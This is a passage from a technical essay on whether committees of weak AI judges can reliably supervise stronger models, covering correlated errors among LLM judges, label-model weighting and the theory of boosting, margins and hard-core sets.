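The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three datasets. Kohli chose the best judge using the same questions that measured its accuracy, so some of its lead is luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions, whereas a model that assumes independent errors predicts fewer than one. When all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the panel's accuracy. Rewording the prompt made little difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the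 correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Better weighting recovered little of the loss. On MNLI, weighting judges by their accuracy against the correct labels raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independent votes.

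That conclusion is too strong for three of the four tests. Putting all the weight on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weights proportional to accuracy favor better judges only slightly. A judge with 84% accuracy gets 1.2 times the weight of a judge with 70%, whereas log-odds weights would give it almost twice the weight. More importantly here, none of the combinations that Kohli reports beat the best judge by more than half a point.

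#### Whether the disputed questions explain the result

A sceptic could object that Kohli chose a dataset known for human disagreement. Kohli acknowledges that the "correct" label may be only the most popular opinion. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all give the second answer have not clearly shared an error.

Several results count against this as a full explanation. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, the figure was 2.0. Differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained 7% of the MNLI gap when questions were sorted into three levels of difficulty and 13.5% when they were sorted into ten. This control is incomplete, because a question can be easy for people and still mislead every model. But a committee of models would fail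 on such a question whether we call the question difficult or the failure a shared error.

The objection is stronger against the size of the accuracy loss. Accuracy was 22 points below what independent voting would give on MNLI but only 7 points below on RewardBench, partly because judges who are right more often have fewer errors to share. The 22-point figure should not be applied to tasks with clear answers. The number of effective votes is low and varies much less across the tests.

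### Which models make the same mistakes

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test, because two models can both be wrong without giving the same answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

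Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics went with higher agreement. More accurate models made more similar mistakes in both datasets, but accuracy mattered more than a common origin on Helm and less on HuggingFace. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, a common company added 6.6 points and a common architecture 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5.

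Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They compare the agreement observed between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

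The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. For plain yes-or-no votes by equally accurate supervisors, it equals the correlation ρ. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to be the main cause of the rise.

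Errors in the answer keys may contribute to this trend. When a key is wrong, accurate models tend to give the same correct answer and so appear to share a mistake. But if the trend is mostly real, it complicates supervision, because a developer who replaces weak supervisors with better ones gets fewer errors from each, but a larger share of those errors coincide.

A supervisor can also share errors with the model it judges. Goel and colleagues gave nine models free-text answers from 39 models to mark without a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. However, on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A student model also gains less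 from a weak supervisor's labels when the two models are similar.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The same problem appears with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

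The vote lost to the best model partly because the models' errors were correlated and partly because every model's vote counted equally. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weaker models could outvote the strongest even without sharing a misconception. But if the errors had been independent, the majority would have done far better at these accuracies, so the errors must have overlapped considerably.

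At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models had guessed independently at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on about 98.7%. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the group "knows" the answers but that voting cannot recover them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because random guessing would produce nearly the same figure. A committee can use a correct answer only if something distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

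Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option and found that the groups consisted of models with similar ability rather than models from the same developer. This measure includes agreement on correct answers, so accurate models would form a group even if their errors were independent. The measures that Kim and Goel used avoid this problem.

### How shared errors mislead a label model

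A label model, which infers accuracy from agreement, can make a committee with shared errors worse. Suppose two members are copies of the same model and are right 70% of the time, while a third is right 80% of the time and errs independently of them. The copies always agree, so their agreement moment is 1. Each agrees with the third member on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, which gives a moment of 0.24. The formula from Fu and colleagues then produces

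$$a_1=a_2=\sqrt{\frac{1\times0.24}{0.24}}=1,\qquad a_3=\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.24}{1}}=0.24$$

Accuracy is (1 + a)/2, so the label model estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the best member's at 62%. The committee therefore always follows the copies and is right 70% of the time. The company would have done better to use the best member alone.

This happens even if the two weaker members are not exact copies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 79% of questions. The label model then estimates their accuracy at 88% and the third member's at 66%, so it still gives the two weaker members more weight than the best one.

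In experiments, Dawid and Skene's method has done both better and worse than a simple majority vote. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgements of 11 to 20 small and medium-sized language models. On a dataset for judging which of two replies is better, Dawid and Skene's method was right 55.1% of the time, against 70.1% for the majority. On a set of toxicity judgements, it was right 73.5% of the time, against 69.1% for the majority. A company without correct labels would not know whether the method was improving on the majority or doing worse.

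Unusually frequent agreement can be a warning that supervisors are not independent. Nine independent supervisors who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only about 4% of yes-or-no questions. But Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that easy questions and unequal accuracy also reduce disagreement. Only agreement beyond what these two factors explain is evidence of dependence, and measuring it requires knowing how accurate the supervisors are. On any one question, a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

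Contradictions can prove that two models share some errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false. The check misses the shared error if both models accept only the false statement. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false, but contradictions could establish a rate of only 2% to 11%.

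### What remains in favour of committees

Panels often beat their average member by a wide margin. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their majority vote reached 72.0%. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below their majority vote. The average is a reasonable benchmark for a company that cannot tell which supervisor is best, because it is the expected accuracy of one chosen at random. Kohli observes that an influential 2024 result in favour of judge panels relied on comparison with the average. But beating the average does not show that a panel beats its best member. A panel can also fail to beat the average, as the invented committee with 57.4% accuracy shows.

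Committees whose members make correlated errors sometimes beat their best member. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers that use the same underlying model but receive different inputs. They are right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. This is a gain of one percentage point over the best classifier, whereas independent errors would have given a gain of about 7.6 points, to 94.3%. The classifiers' similar accuracy helped, because it left little risk of weaker members outvoting a much better one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes and still did better than every individual judge. A committee can therefore beat its best member even when its effective number of votes is low.

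#### Modelling the dependence

Developers can try to estimate the supervisors' shared errors and discount them. Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, treats each judge's scores as the result of both the answer's true quality and other features that influence several judges, such as its length.

1. It uses the pattern of correlations to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges.
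2. It takes the factor behind the most shared variation to be quality.
3. It combines the scores with weights that reflect how strongly each judge responds to that factor.

The other version sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent once quality and the other factors are known. It then recovers the judges' accuracies from three-way patterns, extending the idea behind Fu and colleagues' formula.

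On one set of scores, CARE's average error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote, but only 9% lower than that of a plain average. On preferences between summaries, its three-group version was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best other method. The three-group version beat majority voting on all six classification and preference datasets, while the version based on correlations alone did worse than majority voting on three.

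Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit as ordinary weighting, but did not test CARE on the nine-judge panel. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that modelling dependence can help more than Kohli allows. However, they mainly compare against other ways of combining judges rather than against the best judge, so their results don't settle whether such a committee supervises better than its best member.

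CARE also depends on quality being the strongest influence the judges share. If a whole committee prefers long answers more consistently than it recognizes good ones, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk, which again requires trustworthy labels. Even a perfect model of the dependence cannot add information that the votes lack. In the example of the two copies, a label model that accounted for the copying would follow the third member and be right 80% of the time, the same as the best member alone.

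#### Choosing members that differ

A developer could instead look for supervisors that make different mistakes, most obviously by using models from different companies. The evidence for this method is mixed. In SynthAVE, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the panel's seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

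Lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors, because the members' own error rates matter as well. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often two supervisors both accept a false claim from the rates p₁ and p₂ at which each does so:

$$\Pr(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two supervisors each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share that both accept to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, both accept 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

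Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models. They read the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a pair than by checking who made the models.

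Such measurements need correct labels, but not many. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 questions. The labelled questions would have to resemble the ones the committee will judge, which is hard to arrange when the supervisors can't check the student's work.

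## Boosting and the weak-learning condition

If a committee's members share errors, a developer could use boosting, which trains each new member to be right where the others are wrong. Boosting's guarantee holds even if errors are not independent, but it requires correct labels and a training method that can always produce another classifier better than guessing.

If a learning method reliably finds rules that are slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no task, does it follow that some efficient method can find rules that are almost always right? Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant raised this question in 1988. Kearns (1988) called it the hypothesis boosting problem in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project written that December, and left it open.

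### The exact condition

A *weak learner* is a training procedure that takes weighted, labelled examples and returns a classifier. It differs from a weak supervisor, which supplies the labels. Theorists sometimes call boosting "weak-to-strong learning", but by "strong" they mean accurate, and boosting involves no larger student model.

The *edge* of a classifier, written γ, is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half. A weak learner satisfies the *weak-learning condition* if there is a fixed γ > 0 such that, for every distribution D over the examples, it returns a classifier h with

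$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,h(x)\neq y(x)\,]\le\tfrac12-\gamma$$

where y(x) is the correct label. On a finite training set, a distribution is a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each example counts. The formal definition allows the learner to fail occasionally, because it may draw an unrepresentative sample. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) uses this fixed-edge form, while Kearns and Valiant let the edge shrink slowly as the problem grows.

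Compare this with a fixed classifier that is right on 550 of 1,000 questions. With equal weights, it has an edge of 0.05. The edge disappears if the share of the weight on the 450 questions it gets wrong rises from 45% to 50%, and its accuracy falls to zero if those questions carry all the weight. No fixed classifier that makes any mistakes can satisfy the condition by itself, but a learner can, because it may return a different classifier for each set of weights.

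Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, illustrate this with an expert on horse racing. The expert cannot state a complete betting strategy, but can always suggest a rule of thumb when shown the data for a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse with the most recent wins. The expert may suggest a different rule for a different set of races. The expert represents the learner, and each rule is a classifier.

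The requirement to succeed on every distribution rules out edges that come from a few easy questions. In an example by Kearns, 1% of the questions have obvious answers and the rest encode a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Answering the easy questions and guessing the others gives an accuracy of 50.5%, but even 51% would require progress on the cryptographic problem. The edge disappears when the distribution gives no weight to the easy questions.

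A classifier can also have an edge just because one answer is more common. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, point out that if 80% of the examples are labelled yes, a classifier that always says yes meets a requirement of 60% accuracy. If the examples are reweighted so that yes and no count equally, that classifier is right only half the time, and the learner has to find something informative.

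With more than two possible labels, beating random guessing is not enough for boosting to work. Suppose a learner always recognizes label C but cannot tell A from B. If it guesses between A and B, it is right at least half the time on average, however the examples are weighted, compared with one third for random guessing among all three. Boosting still cannot separate A from B. The simplest extension of boosting to several labels therefore still requires each classifier to be right more than half the time.

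### Schapire's three classifiers

Kearns constructed a case in which running the weak learner many times on the same data and taking a majority vote fails. Each example has five features that can be present or absent, and the correct answer is yes when the first is present. The learner starts with a rule that requires all five. It drops a requirement whenever it sees a yes example that lacks that feature, and stops once the rule accepts more than half of the yes examples.

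Suppose 51% of the yes examples lack only the second feature, 24% lack only the third, 24% only the fourth, and 1% only the fifth. In 51% of runs, the first yes example lacks the second feature, so the learner drops that requirement, finds that the rule now accepts 51% of yes examples, and stops. With enough runs, these identical rules form a majority, and the vote also accepts only 51% of yes examples. Extra runs on the same distribution mostly repeat the same mistakes. To show that the vote cannot reach arbitrarily high accuracy, Kearns needed only the fact that it misses the last 1%.

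In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) answered Kearns and Valiant's question by changing the distribution of training examples between runs of the weak learner. His basic construction uses three classifiers.

1. Train the first classifier on the original distribution.
2. Change the weights so that the examples it gets right carry half the total and the examples it gets wrong carry the other half. The first classifier is now no better than a coin flip. Train the second classifier on this distribution.
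3. Keep only the examples on which the first two disagree, and train the third classifier on those.
4. Answer new questions by majority vote. When the first two agree, their answer stands, and otherwise the third decides.

Schapire proved that if each classifier has an error of at most β on its own training distribution, the majority has an error of at most 3β² − 2β³ on the original one. For β = 0.3, this bound is 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216, or 21.6%, which is the error of a majority of three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time.

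An example with 1,000 equally weighted questions shows why. The first classifier gets 300 of them wrong. The second classifier has an error of 30% on its own distribution, but different sets of mistakes can produce that error. The table shows three possibilities.

| Where the second classifier errs | Both wrong | First two disagree | Third wrong on these | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 30% of the first's mistakes and 30% of its correct answers | 90 | 420 | 126 | 216 |
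| Only on the first's mistakes | 180 | 120 | 36 | 216 |
| Only where the first is right | 0 | 720 | 216 | 216 |

In the top row, the errors of the first two classifiers are independent. In the second row, they coincide more often than they would by chance, but this leaves fewer disagreements for the third classifier to get wrong. In the last row, the first two never err together, but they disagree often, so the third makes more mistakes and the total error is the same as in the other rows.

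The algebra shows that this always happens when all three errors equal β. In the second distribution, let u be the weight of the examples that both classifiers get wrong and v the weight of those that only the second gets wrong, so that u + v = β. Back in the original distribution, both are wrong with probability 2βu, only the second is wrong with probability 2(1−β)v, and only the first is wrong with probability β − 2βu. The majority is wrong whenever both are wrong, and on a fraction β of their disagreements:

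$$2\beta u+\beta\,[\,2(1-\beta)v+\beta-2\beta u\,]=\beta^2+2\beta(1-\beta)(u+v)=3\beta^2-2\beta^3$$

Only the sum of u and v matters, so how the errors overlap makes no difference. Boosting therefore lowers the error rate from 30% to 21.6%, as voting does when errors are independent, without needing that independence. It does so by choosing what each classifier trains on, which requires the correct labels to identify where the first classifier was wrong.

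The construction can then be repeated, with each three-classifier majority taking the place of a single classifier. Starting from 30%, the bound on the error falls to 21.6% with 3 classifiers, 12.0% with 9, 4.0% with 27 and 0.5% with 81. Progress is slower at first when the edge is small. An error of 45% falls only to 42.5%, which raises the edge from 5 points to 7.5. Each level trains on distributions that the level above creates, so the learner needs an edge on those distributions as well as on the original data.

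Schapire's algorithm also needs examples that the first classifier gets wrong, and finding them can take many random draws if that classifier is rarely wrong. The algorithm therefore estimates the classifier's error first, and returns that classifier if it is already accurate enough.

The result means that a class of tasks is weakly learnable exactly when it is learnable to any desired accuracy, so the weak-learning condition is much more demanding than an edge of a few points over guessing suggests. Schapire notes that if no efficient method can reach 99.9% accuracy on a class of tasks, then on some distribution no efficient method does even slightly better than guessing.

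Votes of votes use more classifiers than necessary. *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (Freund, 1990) gave a method that combines the smallest possible number. But Freund's and Schapire's early algorithms both required the developer to know in advance how accurate the weak classifiers would be, and developers usually don't know this.

### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire removed that requirement with AdaBoost (adaptive boosting), which measures each classifier's error as it runs. Given N training examples with correct labels yᵢ coded as +1 or −1, the algorithm works as follows.

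1. Give every example a weight of 1/N.
2. Train a classifier hₜ on the weighted examples. Its error εₜ is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give the classifier a vote weight of $\alpha_t=\frac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and the weight of each example it got right by $e^{-\alpha_t}$. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
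5. Return to step 2 until there are T classifiers. The final answer is yes if $f(x)=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x)$ is positive and no otherwise.

AdaBoost's vote weight is half the log-odds weight that is optimal for independent voters. Halving every weight does not change the outcome of a vote, so the two formulas agree. However, AdaBoost calculates each classifier's weight from its error on the reweighted examples, and its guarantee holds whether or not the errors are independent.

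Schapire's lecture slides, *Boosting*, include an example with ten points on a plane. Each weak classifier divides the plane with one vertical or horizontal line. All ten points start with a weight of 0.1, and the first classifier gets three wrong, so its error is 0.30 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42.

AdaBoost then multiplies the weights of the three wrong points by 1.53, which raises each to 0.153, and the weights of the seven right points by 0.65, which lowers each to 0.065. Each group now has a total weight of 0.458. After rescaling, each wrong point has a weight of 1/6 and each right point has a weight of 1/14, so the three wrong points carry half the total weight.

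In every round, the latest classifier has no edge on the new weights. Before rescaling, the examples it got wrong have a total weight of $\varepsilon e^{\alpha}$ and those it got right have $(1-\varepsilon)e^{-\alpha}$, and both equal $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. If the learner returned the same classifier again, its vote weight would be zero and the example weights would not change, so boosting with only one fixed classifier would stall after the first round.

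In Schapire's example, the learner does find new classifiers. The errors reported in the slides are enough to work out which points each classifier gets wrong.

| Round | Error on current weights | Vote weight | Points wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | Three |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.65 | Three that the first classifier got right |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.92 | Three of the four that both earlier classifiers got right |

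Each of the three classifiers built by boosting is right on seven of the original ten points, and no two are wrong on the same point, as in the earlier invented committee. The largest vote weight, 0.92, is less than the sum of the other two, 1.07, so any two classifiers can outvote the third. The vote is therefore right on all ten points.

### How fast the training error falls

The proof that AdaBoost works compares the errors of the final vote with the example weights. Let Zₜ be the total weight just before rescaling in round t. After T rounds, the weight of example i is

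$$D_{T+1}(i)=\frac{e^{-y_i f(x_i)}}{N\prod_t Z_t}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the average of $e^{-y_if(x_i)}$ over the training set equals the product of the Zₜ. When the vote gets an example wrong, $y_if(x_i)$ is zero or negative and the exponential is at least 1. The share of examples that the vote gets wrong can therefore be no larger than the average of the exponentials:

$$\text{training error}\le\prod_t Z_t=\prod_t 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$$

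If we write the error as εₜ = ½ − γₜ, each factor becomes $\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2}$, which is at most $e^{-2\gamma_t^2}$. If every edge is at least γ, then

$$\text{training error}\le e^{-2\sum_t\gamma_t^2}\le e^{-2\gamma^2T}$$

Classifiers that are right 60% of the time on their own weighted examples have an edge γ of 0.1. The bound on training error then falls below 1% when 0.02 T exceeds ln 100 = 4.605, which takes 231 rounds. With an edge of 0.2 it takes 58 rounds, and with 0.05 it takes 922. Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of rounds. Once the bound drops below 1/N, the training error must be zero, because the smallest nonzero error is one mistake in N examples. For 10,000 examples and an edge of 0.1, this takes 461 rounds.

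These figures are upper limits, and the error can fall much faster. In Schapire's example, the bound after three rounds is 52%, but the vote makes no mistakes.

The bound can stay high if the learner gradually runs out of useful classifiers, even when every classifier is better than guessing. If the edge is 0.2/t in round t (0.2, then 0.1, then 0.067), the squares of the edges add up to only about 0.066, however long the process continues, and the bound $e^{-2\sum_t\gamma_t^2}$ never falls below about 88%. This is why the condition requires a fixed edge. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports that in practice the weighted errors do rise from round to round and may even approach one half. It describes finding the conditions under which this rise is slow enough as an open problem.

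### Margins and new examples

A vote with low training error could just have memorized the training set. Early theory predicted that AdaBoost would eventually overfit, meaning that its error on new examples would rise as it added classifiers to fit the training data. Experiments often showed otherwise. Schapire and colleagues used AdaBoost to combine decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests, on a dataset of letters of the alphabet. A single tree was wrong on 13.8% of test examples. The boosted vote had no training errors after five trees, but its test error kept falling as AdaBoost added more.

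| Trees | Training error | Test error | Smallest margin on a training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0.55 |

For comparison, the researchers trained 1,000 trees on random samples of the data, without concentrating on earlier mistakes, and took a simple vote. The vote's test error was 6.6%, much lower than a single tree's but about twice AdaBoost's.

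The last column of the table suggests why more trees helped. The *margin* of an example is the share of the vote weight given to the correct label minus the largest share given to any wrong label. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the vote is right when the margin is positive. In the ten-point example, a point that only the third classifier gets wrong has a margin of (0.42 + 0.65 − 0.92)/1.99, or about 0.08, so the vote is barely right. A point that all three get right has a margin of 1. After AdaBoost has corrected every training error, it keeps concentrating on the examples with the smallest margins, which tends to make the vote more decisive.

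Schapire and colleagues proved that large margins limit the error on new examples. For a yes-or-no task with N training examples and a finite set H of possible weak classifiers, the following holds with high probability for every threshold θ > 0:

$$\text{error on new examples}\le\text{share of training margins}\le\theta\;+\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N\,\log|H|}{N\theta^2}}\right)$$

Here O hides a constant factor and a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so a thousand-member vote with two million parts, such as the boosted letter classifier, can still behave like a simple rule if its margins are large.

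Suppose three quarters of the vote weight on a yes-or-no question is on the correct answer, a margin of 0.5. If we draw 21 members at random, in proportion to their weights and allowing repeats, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. A vote with large margins is therefore close to some much smaller vote. Relatively few small votes are possible, so one of them is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck.

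For a given set of classifiers and a given training set, the weak-learning condition is equivalent to a condition on margins. For every weighting of the training examples, some classifier has an edge of at least γ exactly when some weighted vote of the classifiers is right on every example with a margin of at least 2γ. If such a vote exists, its average margin is at least 2γ under any example weights, so at least one voter must have an edge of at least γ. John von Neumann's min-max theorem gives the converse. AdaBoost finds a vote that is right on every training example without being given the voters' weights, although the margins it guarantees may be smaller than 2γ by a constant factor.

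Margins do not fully explain AdaBoost's performance. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not useful until the training set has tens of thousands of examples, and that AdaBoost does much better in practice than the bounds predict. They also report experiments by other researchers in which changing the vote to increase its smallest margin usually made the test error worse. AdaBoost can also overfit. In Schapire's slides, its test error rises on a small heart-disease dataset where each weak classifier uses a single test and has only a small edge.

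*Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proves an upper bound on AdaBoost's error on new examples that matches the known worst case up to a constant factor. Some newer boosting algorithms have a guarantee that is better than AdaBoost's by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) studies how many labelled examples boosting needs. For a given edge and set of weak classifiers, the number is roughly proportional to 1/error, so halving the error takes about twice as many examples.

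All these guarantees apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training set. If a company boosts classifiers on school exam answers, the guarantees don't cover answers to research questions.

### What AdaBoost needs

For a guarantee of at most 1% training error with an edge of 0.1, AdaBoost needs three things:

- Correct labels on every training example. It uses them to train each classifier, to measure its error and to decide which examples should gain weight. The standard theory, as Kalai and Servedio note, assumes that none of these labels is wrong.
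- Up to 231 fresh classifiers, each trained on weights that did not exist until the previous one was finished. With small language models, this could mean 231 rounds of fine-tuning.
- An edge of at least 0.1 in every round, including late rounds in which most of the weight may be on examples that earlier classifiers found hard.

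## Whether the boosting argument applies to supervisors of a stronger model

Weak supervisors are usually better than guessing, so it is tempting to conclude that boosting could combine enough of them into a reliable supervisor for a strong model. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, propose boosting as one way to strengthen human supervision of models that have begun to outperform people. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

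1. Under every weighting of the questions, some member of the committee has an edge of at least γ.
2. Correct labels show which questions the existing members miss.
3. The developer can train a new member for whatever weighting comes next.
4. The labelled questions resemble the ones that the committee will judge.

If all four premises are true, the theorems about boosting guarantee that a weighted vote of weak supervisors will be right on nearly all the questions that matter. The dispute is therefore about whether the premises are true.

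### Premise 1: some member always has an edge

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) shows how much this premise assumes by treating the committee's task as a game. One player picks a question and the other picks a committee member, each without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins if the member gets the question wrong. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. The first player's probabilities are a weighting D of the questions, and the second player's are a set P of vote weights.

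Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that neither player loses anything by having to announce their probabilities first:

$$\min_P\max_x\Pr_{h\sim P}[h(x)\neq y(x)]\;=\;\max_D\min_h\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq y(x)]$$

On the right side, the opponent announces a weighting of the questions and the committee answers with its best member for that weighting. By Premise 1, this member's error is never above ½ − γ, so the left side must also be at most ½ − γ. On the left side, the committee announces its vote weights and the opponent picks the question on which the largest share of the vote is wrong. So some fixed set of vote weights gives the correct answer at least ½ + γ of the vote on every question, which is a margin of 2γ.

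This gives the equivalence between edges and margins described earlier, which *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (2013) credits to Shalev-Shwartz and Singer. For a fixed committee, premise 1 is therefore true exactly when some weighted vote of the members already gets every question right with that margin, so it is no easier to establish than the conclusion.

Suppose three members answer three questions and each misses a different one. A member's error is the weight of the question it misses. The weights add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or less, and the member who misses that question has a weighted accuracy of at least 2/3. The guaranteed edge is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. On each question two members are right and one is wrong, so with equal votes the margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, twice the edge.

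Adding a fourth question that all three members get wrong removes the edge. With equal weights on the questions, each member is right on only two of the four, and with all the weight on the fourth, each has an accuracy of zero. No vote weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ make the vote right on all four questions, even if some are negative and count a member's vote in reverse. The vote is right on the first three only if v₂ + v₃ − v₁, v₁ + v₃ − v₂ and v₁ + v₂ − v₃ are all positive, which makes their sum, v₁ + v₂ + v₃, positive. It is right on the fourth only if that sum is negative.

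The majority is still right on three of the four questions, while each member is right on only two. A committee that fails premise 1 can therefore beat its best member, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it cannot be right on every question.

The premise can also fail even when every question has at least one member who answers it correctly. In an earlier example, one member missed two questions in ten and the other two members shared the same four mistakes. If the first member's two mistakes carry half the weight and the shared four carry the other half, each member is right on exactly half the questions by weight. The best possible vote follows the first member and is right on 80% of the questions. The premise fails more directly for Kohli's panel, where all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, so no weighting of their votes could have made the panel more than 94.9% accurate.

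For supervision, Premise 1 has to hold across the whole range of questions, including those beyond a small model's ability. A defender of boosting can answer that the committee need not be fixed, because if every member misses a question, the developer can train another that gets it right. Premise 1 then concerns every model the training procedure could produce, such as every possible fine-tuning of a small model. But a model that can memorize its training labels has an edge under every weighting of the training questions, whether or not it has any edge on new ones.

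### Hard-core sets

If the premise fails for a whole class of classifiers, the failure has a definite form. Russell Impagliazzo discovered this in 1995, in a result known as the hard-core lemma. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, state it for any class of yes-or-no classifiers and any small numbers δ and ε. At least one of the following is true:

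- A vote of roughly log(1/δ)/ε² classifiers from the class, with a suitable threshold for saying yes, is right on at least 1 − δ of the questions.
- Some weighting, spread over at least 2δ of the questions, leaves every classifier in the class with an accuracy of at most ½ + ε.

The questions in the second case form a *hard-core set*. For example, if no vote of small models can reach 90% accuracy, all of those models are close to guessing on the same fifth of the questions.

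Kumar (2025) explains in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that it is easy to find a hard set of questions for a single supervisor. If the supervisor gets 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong, we can combine those 100 with any 100 it gets right, and it will be right on exactly half of the 200. Another supervisor makes different mistakes, so its hard set is different. The surprising part of the lemma is that one set can be hard for the whole class of supervisors at once.

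Klivans and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, show that Impagliazzo's proof is a boosting algorithm. The proof assumes there is no hard-core set, so for every sufficiently spread-out weighting of the examples, some classifier does better than chance. It then combines these classifiers into an accurate vote.

1. Give every question a weight of 1 and find a classifier with an edge.
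2. For each question, count how far the correct votes so far outnumber the wrong ones.
3. Give the question a weight of 1 if the vote is wrong or tied, 0 if the vote is right by a wide margin, and something in between if it is narrowly right.
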